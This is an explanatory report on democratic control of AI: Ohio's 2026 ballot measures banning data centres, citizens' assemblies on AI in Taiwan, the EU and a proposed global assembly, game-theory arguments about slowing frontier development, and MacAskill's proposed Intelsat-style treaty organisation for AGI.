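| Ban on all data centres | Granville 82%, Upper Sandusky 77%, Hubbard 76% |
| Ban on data centres above 25 megawatts | Trenton 80%, Sunbury 79%, Pataskala 74%, Piqua 67%, Defiance 65%, Conneaut 64%, Oregon 61% |
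| Ban on data centres above 7.5 megawatts | Urbana 77% |
| Reversal of a decision to rezone land | Wilmington, four votes, at least 79% in each |
| Zoning review for "higher-impact development" | Monroe Township 60%, Sprigg 53% |
| Citywide vote on each very large development | Grove City 54.6% |
| Conditions on tax incentives, and noise limits | Perry 87% |
| Agreement between a village and a developer | Ashville, 82% against |
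| Advisory question on allowing data centres | Monroeville, 87% against |
| Recall of officials | Piqua, three commissioners, at least 70% each; Urbana, the mayor, 73% |

These figures come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, which used unofficial counts. Some reports mention 18 Ohio communities and others 21 issues because voters in 18 places decided at least one measure, and Wilmington voters decided four. Including the four recalls would bring the number of issues to 25.

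Most of the 11 Ohio bans would have passed even if they had needed two-thirds of the vote. Seven clearly exceeded that share, and Piqua's was close to it. Only those in Defiance, Conneaut and Oregon fell short. The milder measures in Sprigg and Grove City had less support, and both would have failed under a 60% threshold.

Some places outside Ohio approved temporary moratoriums, but none of the Ohio measures was one. Voters in one Kansas community approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban early.

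The one result in the industry's favour was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected an amendment that would have made the local government hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. This was not a vote for a data centre, as a resident who thought existing procedures were good enough could also have opposed the amendment. Two more votes were due in December, one in Arkansas on the 1st about financing data centres and another in North Dakota on the 15th about prohibiting them.

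### What a town's vote can bind

The Ohio votes will mainly affect future projects. WVXU reported that projects already under construction or with permits would largely go ahead. American courts often protect owners who obtained a permit and began building before the rules changed. Recalling the Piqua commissioners who approved a Meta data centre in 2025 therefore punished them but did not necessarily reverse their decision.

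A city's voters can overrule their council by amending the city charter, but the state can still overrule the city, a power called preemption. Ohio's constitution lets cities make local rules that do not conflict with the state's general laws. In 2015 the Ohio Supreme Court held that Munroe Falls could not use its ordinances to block an oil and gas well that the state had permitted. If Ohio's legislature created a similar permit system for data centres, it could weaken or cancel the local bans.

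An amendment to the state constitution would prevent this. The group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures to put a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts to a statewide vote in 2027. It had about 150,000 signatures in November 2026, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). It needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Because turnout was unusually high in the 2026 election, when the local bans passed, the requirement will probably rise from 413,387 to more than 459,000.

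The campaign also wants a full 12-month moratorium. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, promised a conditional moratorium, but an organiser of Conserve Ohio dismissed it because it would still leave the state "open for business".

Federal law can override a state constitution as well as a city charter. Congress could set national rules on where companies may build data centres, or ban new ones, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. A president has less power to override state law alone. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge in court state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome, but a court must still find legal grounds to strike each one down. Klaus and colleagues note that the order proposes leaving child safety to the states, which gives a law like SB 1119 some protection that a broader state law on AI models lacks.

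Landowners can also challenge ballot measures in court. In 1976 the US Supreme Court upheld a rule in Eastlake, Ohio, that required 55% of voters to approve any change in land use. It found that voters could keep this power for themselves, but said that an arbitrary restriction would be invalid even if they approved it. A developer seeking to overturn one of the 2026 bans on this ground would have to show that the ban had no reasonable connection to noise, water, power or another legitimate local concern.

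### Whether the majority was a tyranny

People who live near a data centre have an obvious stake in the decision. Besides electricity bills and noise, Ohio residents told WVXU they were worried about pollution, water and secrecy around planned projects. The people who lose from a ban are more scattered, and include landowners who hoped to sell, workers who might have built or run the centre, and people elsewhere who would have used its computing power.

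Industry groups emphasise what the towns could lose. A study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimates that data centres will have brought the state $40 billion in investment by 2030, as well as jobs and tax revenue. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said that communities rejecting data centres could miss out on economic opportunities. But residents are entitled to turn down a benefit to themselves if they think the drawbacks are too great, so the argument is more persuasive when it concerns losses to outsiders, who had no vote.

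The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that local communities should decide whether to allow data centres, even when they say no. It objects to a national ban and warns that the wider movement against data centres will harm people outside the places that voted. Small businesses may find computing power harder to obtain, and companies may build abroad. It cites a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia, though it does not show that Google would otherwise have built in the United States.

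In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Masley raises a more basic objection. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, and the majority stops them because it considers their religion false. Masley thinks opponents of data centres often treat AI users similarly, as a minority whose wishes don't count. He notes that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, and that nobody would normally ban a product because twice as many people disliked it as liked it.

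The comparison shows why a town's majority should not control every building, but the two minorities would lose different things. Muslims who cannot build a mosque may have nowhere nearby to worship, and a 2000 federal law restricts zoning that substantially burdens religious practice. Chatbot users in Trenton can still use a chatbot that runs in another state. They would lose much more if nearly every town banned data centres, because the bans together would leave too little computing power, even if each one could seem harmless by itself.

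Masley also argues that data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industries do, and that many stories about the harm they cause are false. If he is right, a town that bans a data centre but welcomes an equally noisy factory treats similar owners differently. Residents can answer that voters may refuse a large industrial site without proving that it would be a disaster. Angela Huffman, who campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, said that she did not oppose AI in general, but objected that developers received tax incentives while residents had few opportunities to comment.

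Some campaigners fit Masley's description better. An organiser of Conserve Ohio said he did not want anyone to dig another shovelful of earth for a data centre anywhere in the world. He was willing to give up some of his own internet access for this, but a worldwide ban would impose that choice on people who were unwilling.

Landowners have the clearest individual loss, since a ban can wipe out most of the money they expected from a sale. American property law gives them limited protection. In 1926 the US Supreme Court upheld zoning in Euclid, Ohio, even though a landowner claimed it had cut the value of its land by about three-quarters. Wilmington's voters reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres from housing to light industry, so the owners lost a more profitable use of their land but kept the uses they had before. That loss is real, but it is hard to say that it violates their basic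 interests.

Local voters can also overlook outsiders' interests when they approve a project. Suppose that each year a data centre would bring a town of 2,000 households $1.5 million in taxes, cause $500,000 worth of noise and disruption there, and add $20 to the electricity bill of each of the region's 100,000 households. The town would gain $960,000 after paying its own higher bills, so its residents have reason to vote yes. But the region's bills would rise by $2 million, leaving the region as a whole $1 million worse off. The town's voters have the best claim to decide about noise, but a state or regional body would represent more of the people who pay the higher electricity bills.

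By the definition used here, most of these bans are not a tyranny of the majority, because the losing side mainly lost money or convenience. The risk is greater with a rule like Grove City's, which applies to any development of 50 acres or more, not only data centres. Voters there could reject housing or a religious school because they disliked the people who would use it. A court could protect those people only if they proved unlawful discrimination.

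### Changing the threshold for an initiative

In 2026, Missouri voters rejected a proposed amendment that would have made initiatives harder to pass by requiring any constitutional amendment that citizens put on the ballot to win a majority in each of the state's eight congressional districts.

This would have been a far stricter rule than an ordinary double majority. If the same number of people voted in each district, an initiative could win 90% in seven of them and 49% in the eighth, almost 85% overall, and still fail. Just over half of the voters in one district, or about one in 16 statewide, could block it.

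Supporters of such rules can argue that they stop cities from imposing constitutional changes on rural areas. But the Missouri rule would have protected any district that opposed a change, whatever its reasons, and would not have protected a minority spread evenly across the state. It would also have applied only to amendments proposed by citizens. Those proposed by the legislature would still have needed only a simple statewide majority, even to reverse an amendment that citizens had passed in every district.

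The proposal itself needed only a simple statewide majority. If it had passed, 51% of voters could have prevented a later 80% from amending the constitution by initiative. Dworkin's argument for protecting future majorities from the present one supports the voters who rejected the new limit. A state that wants a higher threshold could at least require the proposal for it to meet that same threshold.

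Ohio's voters made a similar choice in August 2023, when they rejected a plan to require 60% of the vote for constitutional amendments. If Conserve Ohio gathers enough signatures, its ban will need only a simple majority. The lower threshold makes it easier for residents to overrule a legislature that sides with developers, but 51% of the state's voters could also ban large data centres in a town where most people want one.

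### An indirect vote on AI

The data-centre bans control AI only indirectly. Most of the Ohio bans set a limit in megawatts, so they can block a centre that stores hospital records but allow a smaller one that runs a dangerous model.

If enough places refused data centres, companies would find it harder and more expensive to add computing power, which could slow AI development. Some voters may want that, but a shortage of computing power would affect medical research and office software as well as the most advanced models. Those voters could not exempt useful systems or lift the limit once a model had passed its safety tests.

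The results also don't show how many people were voting about AI. Cato cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. This is consistent with the exit poll in which more than half said the subject weighed heavily on their choice, because an issue can matter to a voter without being the most important one. But both polls combine AI with data centres, so they can't distinguish fear of superintelligence from concern about higher electricity bills.

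A statewide initiative could let voters decide on AI rules directly, such as requiring an independent safety test before a company releases a frontier model. California's rejected and withdrawn drafts show that the sponsor would have to choose the wording and pay for the campaign. Cato warns that a state law on model safety can become a national rule in practice, because a developer may change its model everywhere to comply. Californians would then be deciding for many people who couldn't vote on the measure. If the developer instead withheld the model from California, the law would protect residents only from harms that don't cross state lines.

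## Citizens' assemblies on AI, from Taiwan to a proposed global assembly

The sponsors of a ballot initiative write its text, and voters can only accept or reject it. A citizens' assembly gives a say to far fewer people, chosen by lot, but they can question witnesses and rewrite a proposal before they vote on it. Cambridge's board of residents worked similarly in 1976, except that the city manager picked its members. Taiwan, the European Union and a county in Washington State have used versions of the method on questions that include AI. In 2026, two of the method's best-known advocates proposed a global assembly.

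### How an assembly works

Organisers first invite a large number of people at random. Most do not reply, and those who do usually differ from the rest of the population, so a second lottery among the volunteers fills quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region. Suppose 40% of a country's adults have a degree, but 700 of the 1,000 volunteers for a 100-seat assembly are graduates. The organisers would draw 40 members from the 700 graduates and 60 from the other 300 volunteers. Each graduate would have about a 6% chance of a seat, compared with 20% for each of the other volunteers.

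*Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes this kind of lottery, also known as sortition, as giving every person a roughly equal chance of selection. People may have a roughly equal chance of being invited, but anyone who ignores the invitation has no chance of getting a seat. Quotas can correct a shortage of non-graduates, but neither they nor the weighting in Meta's forums can correct a shortage of people who distrust the organisers and rarely reply.

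Members then read briefing materials, question experts and talk in small groups, where a facilitator tries to give everyone a turn. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They looked at bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, and at how AI might make county services more efficient. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

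Assemblies often require a supermajority, such as 80%, before they adopt a recommendation. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* makes finding "super majority common ground" part of the method. A high threshold is useful partly because a small random sample can differ from the public by chance. If the public is evenly split on a proposal, at least 24 of 40 randomly drawn members will start out on the same side about a quarter of the time, so a 60% vote in a group that small is weak evidence about the country. The chance that 32 or more would start out in favour is less than one in 10,000. An 80% vote is therefore very unlikely to result from the random draw alone, although members may have moved towards the same view because of what they heard.

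An assembly can also answer questions that a poll can't. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), Frazier notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge competing proposals. An assembly member who has studied a licensing law for three weekends can say which version they would accept and what would change their mind. But all the members hear the same evidence, so a misleading briefing could skew everyone's judgment.

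People who were not picked have no vote in an assembly and cannot remove its members. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* connects this to the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who used the term "descriptive representation" for the idea that people should be represented by others who resemble them. An assembly member may share a nurse's age, income and home town, but he does not have to explain his vote to her.

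The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, and notes that AI companies have funded work inspired by these ideas. A company has some reason to prefer them, because an assembly disbands after its last session, while a trade union or political party can keep up the pressure if the company ignores the result.

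### Taiwan's assembly of March 2024

In early 2024 fraudsters were using deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings of real people, in online advertisements. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has said the country could not respond with top-down censorship, so the ministry asked the public what to do. On 23 March it held an online assembly about "information integrity", meaning whether people can trust what they see and read online.

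According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. The organisers selected participants from the respondents to match the population by sex, age and place of residence. They also recruited about 50 digital professionals through companies and online networks. 447 people took part, and 436 completed surveys before and after the discussions.

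The ministry's figures do not support Tang's description of the members as also mirroring the population in education and occupation. About 88% of members had a college or postgraduate degree, a far higher share than among Taiwanese adults. The organisers had wanted 53.6% of members to be people who needed a computer or the internet for work, in line with a national survey of employees, but the actual share was 92.7%. People who rarely go online, some of whom may be especially vulnerable to fake advertisements, had little chance of being heard.

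The event took one afternoon. Members watched two short videos and met in 44 groups of about ten on a Stanford University platform that managed speaking turns automatically. The project team had written a booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, and seven experts had reviewed it. Each group chose two questions for a panel of academics.

Tang says that members had to convince the other nine people in their group before an idea could go further. But the published levels of support come from individual surveys about proposals the organisers wrote. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, lists the decision method as an opinion survey. The event was therefore closer to Meta's Community Forums than to an assembly that drafts recommendations and votes on them.

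The table shows the share of members who supported some of the proposals. The "before" figures follow from the changes that the ministry reported.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should have primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should have primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose heavy fines on platforms whose misuse of AI damages it | 89.9% | 85.5% |
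| The government should suspend AI systems that violate the standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should make users label or watermark AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The first two results are hard to reconcile, because at least 71% of members must have agreed both that platforms should have primary responsibility and that the government should. The organisers had asked whether Taiwan should strengthen self-regulation or government supervision, but the survey let members avoid choosing. A final vote between the two would have been more useful to anyone drafting a law.

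Support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points, by far the largest change. Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal would have passed before the discussions and failed after them. Members may have concluded that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection, or an expert may have persuaded them. The survey figures don't show which. The ministry compared the same people's answers before and after, without a control group like the one in Meta's forum.

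### How much of the law came from the assembly

On 17 April the Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss how platforms identify AI-generated content and whether the companies would submit their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. According to the ministry, Meta and OpenAI preliminarily agreed to an evaluation. The result was modest, but it came within four weeks and matched a proposal to test models for information integrity, which 88% of members had supported.

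The link to legislation is weaker. Taiwan's cabinet released a draft Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act that spring, and parliament passed the act in July 2024. The draft barred fraudulent content from advertisements on online platforms and required advertisers to disclose deepfakes of people. The ministry says the draft aligns with the public's feedback.

Nine in ten members wanted labels on AI-generated content, and the draft law required them in advertising. But the survey had no question about whether platforms should be liable for the scams they advertise, and the ministry identifies no clause that officials added or changed because of the assembly. The 447 citizens gave the government evidence of public support for stricter rules on platforms, but they can't be said to have written the law.

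Nobody promised before the assembly ended that it would produce a law. In *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs said only that members' views would provide "important references" for policy. This puts the assembly at L1 on the Democracy Levels. To show that an assembly had more influence, a government could publish each proposal beside the clause that adopts it or the reason for rejecting it.

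Volunteers and officials in Taiwan started vTaiwan, an open online consultation process, in the mid-2010s. In 2015 it used Polis to find points of agreement on how to regulate Uber, and the government drew on them in its new rules. Participants in vTaiwan chose to take part, while the 2024 assembly used a lottery, a difference mentioned in a transcript on archive.tw. Ministries did not have to bring issues to vTaiwan or act on the answers, so its influence depended on whether officials wanted to use it. The lottery improved on vTaiwan's recruitment, but the 2024 assembly's influence still depended on officials' willingness to use it.

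### The European panel of 2026

The European Commission now regularly consults panels of people chosen by lot. In November 2026, about 150 people from all 27 member states finished three sessions of the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience and delivered 23 recommendations, The Brussels Times reported. They had spent three months on the subject, compared with the single afternoon in Taiwan.

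AI was one of many subjects the panel discussed, alongside social media safety, media literacy, inequality and preparation for crises. The panel's recommendations fall into four areas: citizens' participation, accountability in politics, information and technology, and social cohesion. Those on information and technology are the closest to AI. They call for reliable information, safer online spaces and better media literacy, and are much less specific than the proposals in the Taiwanese survey. With so many subjects to cover, the panel had little chance to work out a detailed rule for AI systems.

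The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work on democratic resilience and build on the European Democracy Shield, an initiative it presented in November 2025. It did not commit to adopting any of them, so the panel also belongs at L1.

The Commission has the main power to propose EU laws, so it could have promised to submit a bill on any recommendation that passed a set threshold, or to explain publicly why it would not. It could not have promised that the recommendations would become law, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve most EU legislation. Paris's permanent citizens' assembly offers a model for moving from recommendations to implementation through collaborative drafting, which Claudia Chwalisz examines in an essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

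A panel drawn from many countries also has to decide whether to represent people or states. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants and Malta has roughly half a million, so Malta would have had about one-sixth of a seat if seats had strictly followed population. Every member state took part, so the smallest had more than their proportional share. A global assembly would face the same problem with larger differences in population.

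### Landemore's global consultation

In 2023 the political theorist Hélène Landemore, with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, called for citizens' assemblies on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore still thinks national assemblies leading to a global one would be best, but fears there may not be enough time. So in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), she proposes a three-tier process to give a quick result while slower, better ones are under way.

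In the first tier, chatbots would ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Landemore would use the companies' products because nothing else reaches so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta and Google report audiences of a similar size. AI models would turn the answers into a short interim draft within months. The draft could report regions' views separately where they disagree, for example if Western respondents emphasize privacy and others emphasize development, which Landemore considers a more common priority in Africa and India.

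The second tier would bring people together online to discuss the draft with one another, and AI systems would facilitate. Participants could correct or replace what the models had written. In the third tier, countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, in person and online, and ideally referendums too. A global citizens' assembly would then approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene it.

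She cites earlier exercises as evidence that the first two tiers are possible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. In 2022 Meta brought together almost 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Both examples show that companies can collect opinions on this scale, but neither is a reason to expect that a company would follow those opinions. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach would allow.

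### Company platforms and AI summaries

Chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity. Even a billion users would be about one person in eight, and people who avoid AI because they distrust it would be missing. The companies would also be running a consultation on how to limit themselves, and they could influence the answers through the wording of the questions, as Facebook's control of the ballot showed.

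Landemore accepts that a draft produced this way would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents. But American women didn't win a constitutional right to vote until 1920, 131 years after the US constitution took effect. If AI develops as quickly as Landemore fears, the people left out of the first draft won't have that long to be included. She expects the later tiers to replace the draft before it becomes permanent, and relies on governments and the UN to keep companies from taking control of the process. Until somebody pays for those tiers, a company that liked the interim draft could present it as the public's final answer.

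The summaries are another weak point. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. Such a model could write a fluent "global" statement that leaves out what religious communities said. Participants could rank and criticise the Habermas Machine's drafts, but this procedure would be much harder to run with hundreds of millions of people.

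Landemore suggests having several models debate, so that outsiders can see which positions they considered and dropped. This would help if the models made different mistakes, but if nearly all of them lean in the same direction, as *The Economist*'s findings suggest, their agreement could be falsely reassuring. Her second tier, in which people check the text themselves, is a better answer. The organisers could also publish a random sample of the original answers, with personal details removed, so that independent researchers in each region could write their own summaries and compare them.

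In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object more broadly to simulations that replace citizens' participation with an algorithm's picture of them. Landemore's first tier would use real answers, so it is not a simulation in that sense, but it would come close to one if a model guessed the views of people who had not replied.

### Who picks the experts

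Assembly members learn much of what they know about a technical subject from people they did not choose. In Taiwan, a university team working for the ministry wrote the booklet, and seven experts reviewed it and suggested speakers. The members could choose their questions but not who answered them. A panel of only company engineers could have pushed members towards self-regulation even if everything the engineers said was true.

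The risk is greater in *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, an American proposal published in Tech Policy Press. It would give a council of 100 representative citizens two-year terms and three months of training. Experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials, and the federal centre that tests AI models would probably vet them. The council would select three AI constitutions from a pool that included texts by AI companies, but would not write its own. AI companies could therefore help train the people who decide whether to select their texts.

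Landemore's essay does not settle who would choose experts for the later tiers. One solution would be to let opposing groups each nominate speakers and let members call others. Cambridge's board showed the value of this when it cross-examined scientists on both sides. Members would still need somebody to tell them which disputes are serious, but they would not depend on a single organiser for this.

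### A declaration without a court

Landemore's process would produce a document she calls a global AI constitution. It would set principles for governments and companies, unlike the AI constitutions that developers write for their own models. No court could enforce it, but she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades because governments and campaigners kept citing it.

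Landemore acknowledges that many countries violate the declaration daily. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research, supplies of computing power or chips, and diplomatic credibility. This could put pressure on a country that depends on others for chips, but much less on a leading AI power such as the United States, whose companies design the most advanced AI chips and run many of the largest data centres.

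Her comparison with human rights also raises a problem of timing. A declaration that takes decades to gain influence may help govern a technology that people will use for generations, but it would do little about a dangerous model due for release next year.

An assembly can still help with fast decisions if it meets before they arise. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that members set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Another assembly could later judge whether officials kept to them. For example, members might decide that a regulator may suspend a model for 30 days if tests show that it can help attack power grids, but must publish its reasons afterwards. The regulator could then act within hours under a rule that citizens had debated for months. But an assembly can't foresee every danger, and the limits would be only advice unless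 a law made them binding.

### The calls to slow development

In September 2026, people inside the leading AI companies called for slower progress. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he worried that a race pressures teams to skip steps.

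On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, agreeing on safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with China where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, though Altman later stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. Amodei argued that companies in democratic countries should not slow down by more than America's lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

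Governments were less receptive. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks said companies were free to slow down on their own. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that Trump also threatened companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

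The American public seems closer to Coxon's view than to Trump's. Austin cites a poll in which 63% supported pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. But Amodei's three steps gave the public no part in setting the pace.

### Slowing down as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang responded to Amodei's essay on 23 September with *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that the companies are in one race and the American and Chinese governments in another. Each race makes the other harder to stop, because American companies and officials use the fear that China will win as their main argument against binding rules.

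They compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to their post. If any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. In the comparison, the stag is a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead a company or country can gain by racing ahead alone.

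The figures below are invented and show how much one of two rivals values each outcome.

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

Racing is worth 3 whatever the other side does. Slowing down is worth 4 times the probability that the other side also slows down, so it is the better choice only if that probability exceeds 75%. That threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If a company has three competitors and is 90% sure of each, the chance that all three slow down is about 73% (0.9³), assuming that they decide independently, so racing is still the better choice. If inspections raise its confidence in each to 95%, the chance rises to 86% and slowing down becomes the better choice, even if nobody punishes racing.

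Punishment matters if the rivals are instead in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing is worth 5 if the other side slows down, because the winner gains lasting power, and 1 if both sides race. Each side now does better by racing whatever the other does, since slowing down is worth only 4 if the other side also slows down and 0 if it races. A government that learned from inspections that its rival had slowed down would see a good moment to overtake it. A treaty would need penalties large enough to remove the temptation to race.

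Landemore and Tang think the stag hunt is the better description, because a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown if the race may ruin everyone, including the leader. Their argument depends on the rivals believing in that danger. But Trump called the warnings exaggerated, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission said that the country must win the race "absolutely", as Austin reports. A government that holds this view faces the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Stronger evidence of danger might change its mind, but better inspections alone won't.

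### Citizens as witnesses

According to Landemore and Tang, rivals need both verification and a witness every side finds credible. The evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI could supply some verification. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so Landemore and Tang doubt the evaluators could reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government.

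The industry's own plans have a similar weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokerage body works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and that the AI authority has no such supervisor.

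Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Choosing members by lottery would prevent any company or government from filling the assembly with its allies. Randomly chosen people from many countries might also have less reason than an American agency to favour an American company.

Assembly members would still need technical evidence. Most could not tell from a company's training records whether it had kept to an agreed pace, so they would rely on evaluators, and someone would again have to decide who picks the experts. Rivals might accept a mixed team with inspectors from each side. The assembly could then question the inspectors in public when their findings differed.

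Keeping the assembly independent of governments would also be difficult. Organisers could not recruit members in China without the authorities' consent, and those members might be afraid to contradict their government. But an assembly without members from China would not reassure Beijing. Members from other countries could also face pressure at home, though a secret ballot would give them some protection.

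Even a trusted assembly could not set the pace of AI unless someone had agreed to follow it. Companies could sign contracts obliging them to pause if the assembly found a breach. In the United States, Congress could give the assembly's findings legal force, but Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress, so they would need Republican support in both chambers.

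### The campaign at the United Nations

Other groups want to connect assemblies to institutions that already exist. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) considered several options, including citizens' panels that would respond to scientific reports or feed into global summits, and an independent global assembly surrounded by local ones. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025), Patel and Wilson argued for a global assembly that would involve millions of people. They noted that one was being set up but would deal with climate change first.

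The Citizens' Track on AI campaign now combines these ideas. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Missions Publiques, a French group that runs citizens' consultations. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. The campaign wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become a regular part of international decisions on AI. In July 2026 it launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit to help communities run their own assemblies.

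The toolkit could reach people a global lottery would miss, such as those without a reliable internet connection. But communities that organise an assembly are likely to be already interested in AI, so their results would not represent a country or the world. The campaign could use these results to find neglected problems and put them to a group chosen by lot. The UN's member states would then decide whether the conclusions reach its agenda.

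## A treaty organisation in which states vote on AGI

Landemore's global assembly could only advise governments. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a treaty organisation that would own the most advanced AI, with its member states voting on how to build and use it. He calls this plan "Intelsat for AGI" and describes it in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan sets out voting rules in more detail than most proposals for governing advanced AI.

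MacAskill defines AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially every economically useful task people can, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. This is a much higher standard than Lazar and Pascal's, under which AGI need only match the median person. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met MacAskill's standard.

MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress, is sure that many of its details are wrong, and does not currently intend to develop it further. He published it so that a worked-out design would exist if political opinion suddenly changed.

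### How Intelsat limited American control

The plan's model is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat). The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 to own a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but chose a joint system partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

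Members put in capital and received votes according to their use of the system, which Intelsat first estimated from international telephone traffic. The count included long-distance calls within a country, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, so the American share was larger than international calls alone would have made it. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. New members could reduce the founders' shares, but together they could hold no more than 17%, which kept the American share above 50.5%. (Reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so one of these figures is probably slightly off. A starting share of 61% would fit better.)

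With an ordinary majority rule, the United States could have decided everything. The agreement therefore required fourteen kinds of important decision to have 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. But for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. If Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States, European members could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members agreed unanimously on most decisions.

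The founders had agreed to renegotiate these terms later. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and created an assembly in which every country had one vote. A board with weighted votes handled daily management. Under the text reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, each governor's votes matched the part of a member's investment share that came from its use of the system for certain services.

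### Nine founders and their shares

MacAskill's organisation would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, another essential supplier, would not be a founder, because MacAskill thinks leaving it out would make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later.

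| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

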